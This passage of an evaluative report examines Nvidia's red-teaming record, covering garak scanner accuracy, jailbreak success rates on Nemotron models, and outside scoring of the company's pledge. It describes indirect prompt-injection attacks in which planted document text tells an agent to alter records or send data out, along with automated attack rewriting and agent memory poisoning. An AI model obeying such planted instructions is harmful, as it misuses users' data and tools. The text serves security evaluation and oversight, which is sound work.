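The result for context and continuation on Command R is worse, with a reported success rate of 23% and a margin of 26.4 points. The range therefore runs from below zero to 49.4%, or about 1,409 prompts. GPT-4o had an 11% success rate in that category, with a 13.2-point margin. Both ranges include zero, so the results aren't precise enough to show whether any of the attacks worked.

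These ranges are tentative because Brokman and colleagues give no formula for the margin. They draw it as error bars around the success rates, which suggests it is in percentage points. If it is a proportion of the reported rate, Llama's range would narrow to 279–346. Neither reading explains some of the smallest values. For gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find a string of text that breaks its safeguards, garak's margin on Command R was 0.12%. The researchers had labelled only 60 garak replies in that category, so a single wrong verdict would be an error rate of 1.7%. Either the margin is not a simple share of wrong verdicts, or some entries are in the wrong units.

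The labelled replies also match the categories poorly. Those 60 came from a probe for known malicious signatures, which is a different test. For code generation, the researchers labelled replies to toxicity prompts as well as malware prompts. The jailbreak sample fits its category better, so the table above is the most useful part of the results. However, all 120 of its prompts came from one family of attacks.

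The real error rate may have been higher, because the researchers left out ambiguous replies, which an actual scan has to score. Derczynski and colleagues had warned that measuring detector performance is fragile and might require people to label new data for each model.

Using a language model as the judge reduced wrong verdicts but did not eliminate them. PyRIT, which works this way, had the most reliable verdicts overall, but in one case its judge identified harmful information in a reply and still passed the reply because it also included a refusal.

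The choice of scanner made a bigger difference than the choice of model. GPT-4o's jailbreak rate was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. The tools used different prompts and judges, so an attack success rate means little unless the developer also names the scanner, its version and the probes. Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for each kind of vulnerability, and that a scanner below that minimum should not count as testing for that vulnerability, even if it has the right prompts.

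### Changes to the scoring since 2024

garak's developers have since worked on both the statistics and the detectors. Version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals to attack success rates, according to Cankurt. It calculates them by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the results to see how much the rate varies. This would show whether two models differ by more than chance, which the 2024 reports left to the reader. Resampling alone cannot correct a biased detector, however. If a detector misses every reply without a colon, it will miss them in every sample too, and the interval may be narrow but in the wrong place.

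Version 0.15.0 added a classifier for recognising refusals, which should reduce one common source of error. But a reply that does not refuse is not always harmful. It might not address the request, or its instructions might be useless, and someone with relevant knowledge may have to judge whether it is harmful.

Users can group garak's results by several schemes, including the EU AI Act and a list of ten language-model risks from the security organisation OWASP. Derczynski and colleagues noted that different groupings produce different headline results from the same scan, and advised users to choose one that suits their application.

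### Does a scan count as red-teaming?

Many companies use "scanning" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. A Red Hat tutorial by Aracan (2026) does so in its title, *Red team your AI model with garak*. Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* goes further, describing red-teaming that once needed specialist skills as now available through automated workflows.

Nvidia's own definition is stricter, because it separates manual red-teaming from benchmarking. Its 2025 post describes how human testers may back off when they sense that a model is about to refuse, or keep pushing when it seems close to giving way. The post describes a narrower role for garak, which can store an attack once someone has found it and try it on other models, so that developers do not repeat an old mistake. Software engineers call this regression testing. It is valuable, but it does not find new attacks, which red-teaming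 is supposed to do.

Derczynski and colleagues also argued that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark. They designed it for exploration, as part of an assessment by people, and a failure matters only in relation to what the application is supposed to do. Derczynski seemed more favourable to scores that September, when he told the IT University of Copenhagen that model producers should "strive for a good score" with security tools. The two views are consistent if a good score is a minimum. According to the project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, the aim is to lift the "LLM security poverty line". That aim supports getting everyone to do basic checks, but it doesn't imply that those checks are enough.

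Adaptive probes blur the distinction between benchmarking and red-teaming. A program that reads a reply and changes its approach is doing some of what a human attacker does, and as the attacking models improve, it may find weaknesses that people would miss. That seems to count as red-teaming even if no person typed the prompts. But someone still has to choose the goals, check the verdicts and notice failures that no detector was built to find. Using garak to find weak points and then investigating them is red-teaming, and would meet the internal part of item 1 much better than a table of scores from a fixed scan that nobody follows up, which is benchmarking.

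garak has a stronger claim under the part of item 1 that asks companies to advance research on red-teaming. Before it existed, testers often had to adapt code from individual academic papers, much of which ran only in a particular setting. garak put many of those attacks in one free program, and a researcher who discovers another can add it as a new probe. Users can also choose to send the failures they find to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public non-profit archive.

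The 2024 DEF CON listing for garak named Microsoft as a user, and Khoma, Sabodashko and colleagues built their own testing system on it in *Investigation of vulnerabilities in large language models using an automated testing system*. By May 2026 the project had 71 contributors, according to Cankurt. The OECD lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and NVIDIA packages it for NeMo Evaluator, its own software for testing models. This suggests that garak is widely used, but does not show how many models became safer as a result.

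A public attack tool can also help attackers. Derczynski and colleagues accepted that this might happen at first, but argued from experience in cybersecurity that exposing weaknesses leads to better defences. Derczynski also said that every exploit in garak had gone through responsible disclosure, in which researchers warn the developer before publishing. The argument is fairly convincing for garak's known attacks, many of which were already circulating online.

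Nvidia publishes both garak and the Nemotron models, so anyone with enough computing power can scan the models without asking the company, and other researchers can challenge its results. Item 1, however, commits Nvidia itself to external red-teaming, and publishing the tools does not ensure that anyone with the right expertise will use them before a model comes out.

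## Tests of Nvidia's own models, and how outsiders scored the pledge

Nine months after joining the pledge, Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, a large language model that anyone could download. The company's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes three kinds of safety testing: a benchmark called AEGIS, scans with garak, and red-teaming by people.

### Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia created both parts of AEGIS, a set of risky prompts and the classifiers that judge the replies. It gave the prompts to Nemotron and Meta's Llama 3 70B and found the two models about equally safe. Nemotron produced very few unsafe replies, some of them about planning crimes or regulated substances, and Nvidia said it would work on these in later updates. It also warned that the classifier could mistake safe replies for unsafe ones, or the reverse, and that it had not yet checked the classifier's labels against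 human ones.

The garak scans took place at several stages of development and covered ten categories, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks of training data. Nvidia summed up the results as "nominal to good", but the model resisted fewer than 30% of attempted jailbreaks. It refused some requests for malware and answered others, although Nvidia did not check whether the code worked. It also gave confident answers to impossible logic problems.

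garak's detectors were unreliable at the time, but probably not unreliable enough to change the jailbreak result. The largest margin of error that Fujitsu's researchers reported for garak's jailbreak tests was about 17 percentage points. If Nvidia's scan had been off by that much, more than half of the attempts would still have succeeded. This is compatible with the good AEGIS result, because a model can refuse a risky request and then comply when someone disguises it.

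Nvidia described the human red-teaming in a single line. It did not say how many people took part, whether any came from outside the company, what they tried or what they found. Under Nvidia's later definition, the human testing was the part that most clearly counted as red-teaming.

The malware scan covers part of cyber capabilities, one of the five risk areas in item 1. The safety evaluation has no results for biological, chemical or radiological risks, tool use or self-replication. Nvidia deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing jailbreak score, the kind of result that companies are asked to disclose under item 6.

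### Safety training in the 2026 models

Nvidia has put much more work into safety training since then. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it used about 135,000 safety examples, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A third were in English and the rest were translations into six other languages. To check the translations, Nvidia translated them back into English and discarded those that differed too much from the original, about 10–15% in each language.

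Nvidia also trained a specialist model to resist indirect prompt injection. In each exercise, a user made a harmless request that required the agent to read a document, such as a support ticket or a CV. The document contained an instruction to misuse a different tool, for example to change records or send data out. One Nemotron model kept rewriting the instruction until a smaller one followed it, and the company kept only the attacks that worked. The specialist then served as one of more than ten "teachers" whose judgements shaped Ultra's behaviour.

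This is automated red-teaming, and it covers a threat that Nvidia's AI Red Team has often found in practice. The agent fails if it calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen details. That rule leaves little room for dispute, but an agent that revealed the same data in its written answer would pass. The attacks also only had to work against a model much smaller than Ultra.

An outside study, *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), later tested Ultra as an agent handling computer files, finance and telecoms tasks. With no added defences, 74 of 105 direct attacks and 51 of 105 indirect ones succeeded, making Ultra one of the most vulnerable models tested. The study had no version of Ultra without the injection training, so the result does not show how much that training helped. Adding protective software designed for each kind of task cut the successful attacks to 3 direct and 9 indirect,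 and Ultra completed slightly more of its legitimate work. This supports the AI Red Team's advice to put the main controls outside the model.

Nvidia used 11 benchmarks to track Ultra through the stages of training, but none of them measures resistance to attack or knowledge of weapons. The main benchmark table on Ultra's model card has no safety tests either, and NVIDIA (2026) refers readers to separate "subcards" on safety, bias and privacy.

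In October 2026, Nvidia reported that it had trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on largely the same safety data, with additions on demographic bias and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) risks (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026)). Item 1 of the pledge lets a company skip a risk area that is not relevant to a model, but Nvidia could hardly call biological or chemical risks irrelevant after training a model to handle them.

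### Red-teaming before a release

Nvidia says human red-teaming is a critical part of its release decisions. In its 2025 post defining the practice, the company wrote that it postpones a release if a model does not perform as expected, and that it includes red-teaming results in its enhanced model cards. An LLM red team and the AI Red Team do the work.

This policy goes further than the pledge, because item 1 does not require a company to hold back a model that fails. But Nvidia did not name a model it had delayed or give a threshold for failure. It released Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 despite a jailbreak pass rate below 30%, so either the policy came later or Nvidia did not consider that result serious enough.

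Under the company's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which applies from August 2025, each product gets a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score determines the level of oversight. At level 5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment. Simkin and colleagues give Nvidia's own AI ethics committee as an example. At level 4, the head of the business unit approves the assessment. Below that, engineering teams document the results.

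A text generator scores 2 for capabilities, while a model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5. Ultra is a general-purpose model for reasoning, chat and agents, so it seems to belong near the top of the scale, even though Nvidia does not consider such models frontier models. Simkin and colleagues do not score any Nemotron model.

The detailed assessment then scores each hazard with a formula:

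risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. Higher numbers are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher than an obvious one. The total runs from 1 to 64.

The formula has no factor for how many people a hazard would hurt. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16, even if it is a permanent catastrophe. A frequent failure scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 30 if it starts suddenly, passes quickly, strikes at random and is hard to detect. Simkin and colleagues say that comparing hazards is more useful than the exact numbers, but the comparison can rank a minor, recurring failure above a biological attack.

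Simkin and colleagues treat frontier models separately and say that Nvidia would stress-test them against extreme but plausible scenarios. The hazards they list are cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They do not list self-replication, although the assessment considers a model's autonomy. Expert testers would try to draw harmful or forbidden output from the model and attack each of its guardrails separately. Simkin and colleagues do not say whether any of these experts would come from outside Nvidia.

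Much of this is a plan for models that Nvidia says it is not developing, but one provision already applies more widely, as Nvidia treats a garak scan as a "highest-priority assessment" before it releases a model. To test for hazardous knowledge, Simkin and colleagues point to the public benchmark WMDP but report no scores.

### The agent study with Lakera

Nvidia's study with Lakera is a better example of work with outsiders. The researchers tested Nvidia's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches for information and writes reports on biomedical and financial subjects. They designed 22 threat scenarios, including jailbreaks, bias, personal data leaks and poisoning of the agent's memory, according to Help Net Security. Each scenario used 21 attacks, and the researchers ran every attack five times because an agent can respond differently to the same input. They measured the effects at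 three points in the workflow, which produced more than 6,000 results.

The testers inserted harmful text directly at a chosen point and followed it through the later stages, so they did not have to trick the assistant's search tool into finding a malicious document. Some attacks weakened as the assistant summarised and revised its material, while others survived into the final report. This method shows what happens after an attacker gets in, but does not measure how hard that first step is.

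An automated judge scored the results and agreed with human reviewers on 76.8% of a sample. Because they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the sample, small differences between scenarios mean little, although the researchers used the comparison with human reviewers to estimate their margin of error.

The study covers bias as well as security, names the product and comes with public data, so it satisfies more of item 1 than most of what the AI Red Team has published. But Lakera was Nvidia's research partner, not an independent auditor, and AI-Q is an application, so the study does not show that outsiders test Nvidia's new models.

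### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed outside assessment of the pledge. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. In an earlier review, MIT Technology Review asked only the first seven signatories about their progress, so it did not cover Nvidia.

The outside assessors used only information that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Nvidia was Nemotron-4 340B. They scored an indicator zero if they found no adequate evidence, even if the company had done the work.

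Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%. The whole group then settled the other 117, about seven per company. Wang and colleagues call the initial 75.6% "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies received about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

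Nvidia scored 50%, slightly below the 53% average for all companies but above the 44.6% average for those that joined in September 2023. Its results varied widely:

| Commitment | Nvidia | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 25% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 92% |
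| Public reporting | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 25% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% |

Nvidia automatically received a perfect score for marking content because its flagship model did not generate images or audio. Without those four points, Nvidia earned 11 out of 26, or 42%.

Red-teaming was one of Nvidia's best results. It scored two out of three points, the same as Google and Meta, and only Anthropic and OpenAI scored all three. With only three indicators, though, a single disputed decision changes the score by 33 percentage points.

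### Whether the red-teaming points hold up

Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia its point for internal red-teaming on the basis of the June 2023 post that introduced the AI Red Team. A company earned the point if its testing covered misuse, societal risks and national security. They found that Nvidia's testing covered misuse, societal risks and "security concerns", which is not quite the same as national security. They were stricter with Salesforce, which had carried out 19 internal exercises but got no point because it had not shown that the exercises covered the required areas.

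Nvidia probably still deserves some credit here, based on different evidence. The technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes how people tested the model after Nvidia joined the pledge. Wang and colleagues used that report to give Nvidia a separate point for publishing the results of adversarial testing.

The evidence for the external point is much weaker. Nvidia received the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023, where hackers were due to test its NeMo models. Nemotron-4 340B came out ten months later, so the hackers could not have tested it there.

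Wang and colleagues required a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming, and the challenge qualifies. But it falls well short of the continuing programme in item 1, even if some of the hackers were experts. Without the point for the challenge, Nvidia's red-teaming score would fall to 33%, about the average.

Both points therefore rest on things Nvidia had done before it joined on 12 September 2023. The scores aren't wrong for that reason, because Wang and colleagues were measuring whether companies' conduct matched the commitments, and they searched back to the start of 2023. But the scores don't measure whether the pledge changed what Nvidia did. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they had changed.

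Nvidia lost the third point because it had not shown enough testing of areas such as CBRN and cyber capabilities. The point required full coverage of all five risk areas, and only Anthropic and OpenAI earned it. This requirement was stricter than the text Nvidia had agreed to, because Wang and colleagues left out the words "where relevant" when they quoted the list of areas. With those words included, Nvidia might have had an excuse for not testing self-replication in 2024. But leaving out biological and chemical risks is hard to excuse for a general-purpose language model, so the zero is probably fair.

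garak does not appear by name in the reasons for Nvidia's scores. It counted indirectly through the Nemotron-4 report, which includes the scan results. Nvidia's point for safety research went to an open-source toolkit for building safe conversational systems. Since each indicator was worth at most one point, adding garak would have made no difference there.

### What public evidence can miss

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on published documents would miss outside experts whom a company hired but never mentioned. Their December 2024 cutoff also excludes the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, the Lakera study and every Nemotron model of 2026. The newer material would strengthen Nvidia's case on internal testing and tool use, but it would probably not earn the point for risk coverage, because a list of hazards and a set of training examples are not test results.

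Scorers can also overlook evidence that a company has published. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no external point and wrote that they found no relevant evidence. Under another indicator, however, they noted that Amazon reported using external red-teaming. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon named ActiveFence as one of the firms that tested its models for problems such as hate speech and extremism, and said that other specialists tested them for CBRN risks. Amazon had stronger evidence than Nvidia that it had brought in relevant experts.

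Some developers now disclose more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,000 hours of red-teaming with one outside firm, Handshake, and 500 hours with another, Mercor. The work covered biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, child safety and sexual content, and Reflection used failures from earlier rounds to train the model. A third firm, Irregular, tested Beam's hacking skills on private challenges. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the realistic scenarios.

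Reflection's disclosure identifies the testers, the risks and the amount of work without giving an attacker anything useful, and Nvidia could publish the same kind of information about Nemotron.
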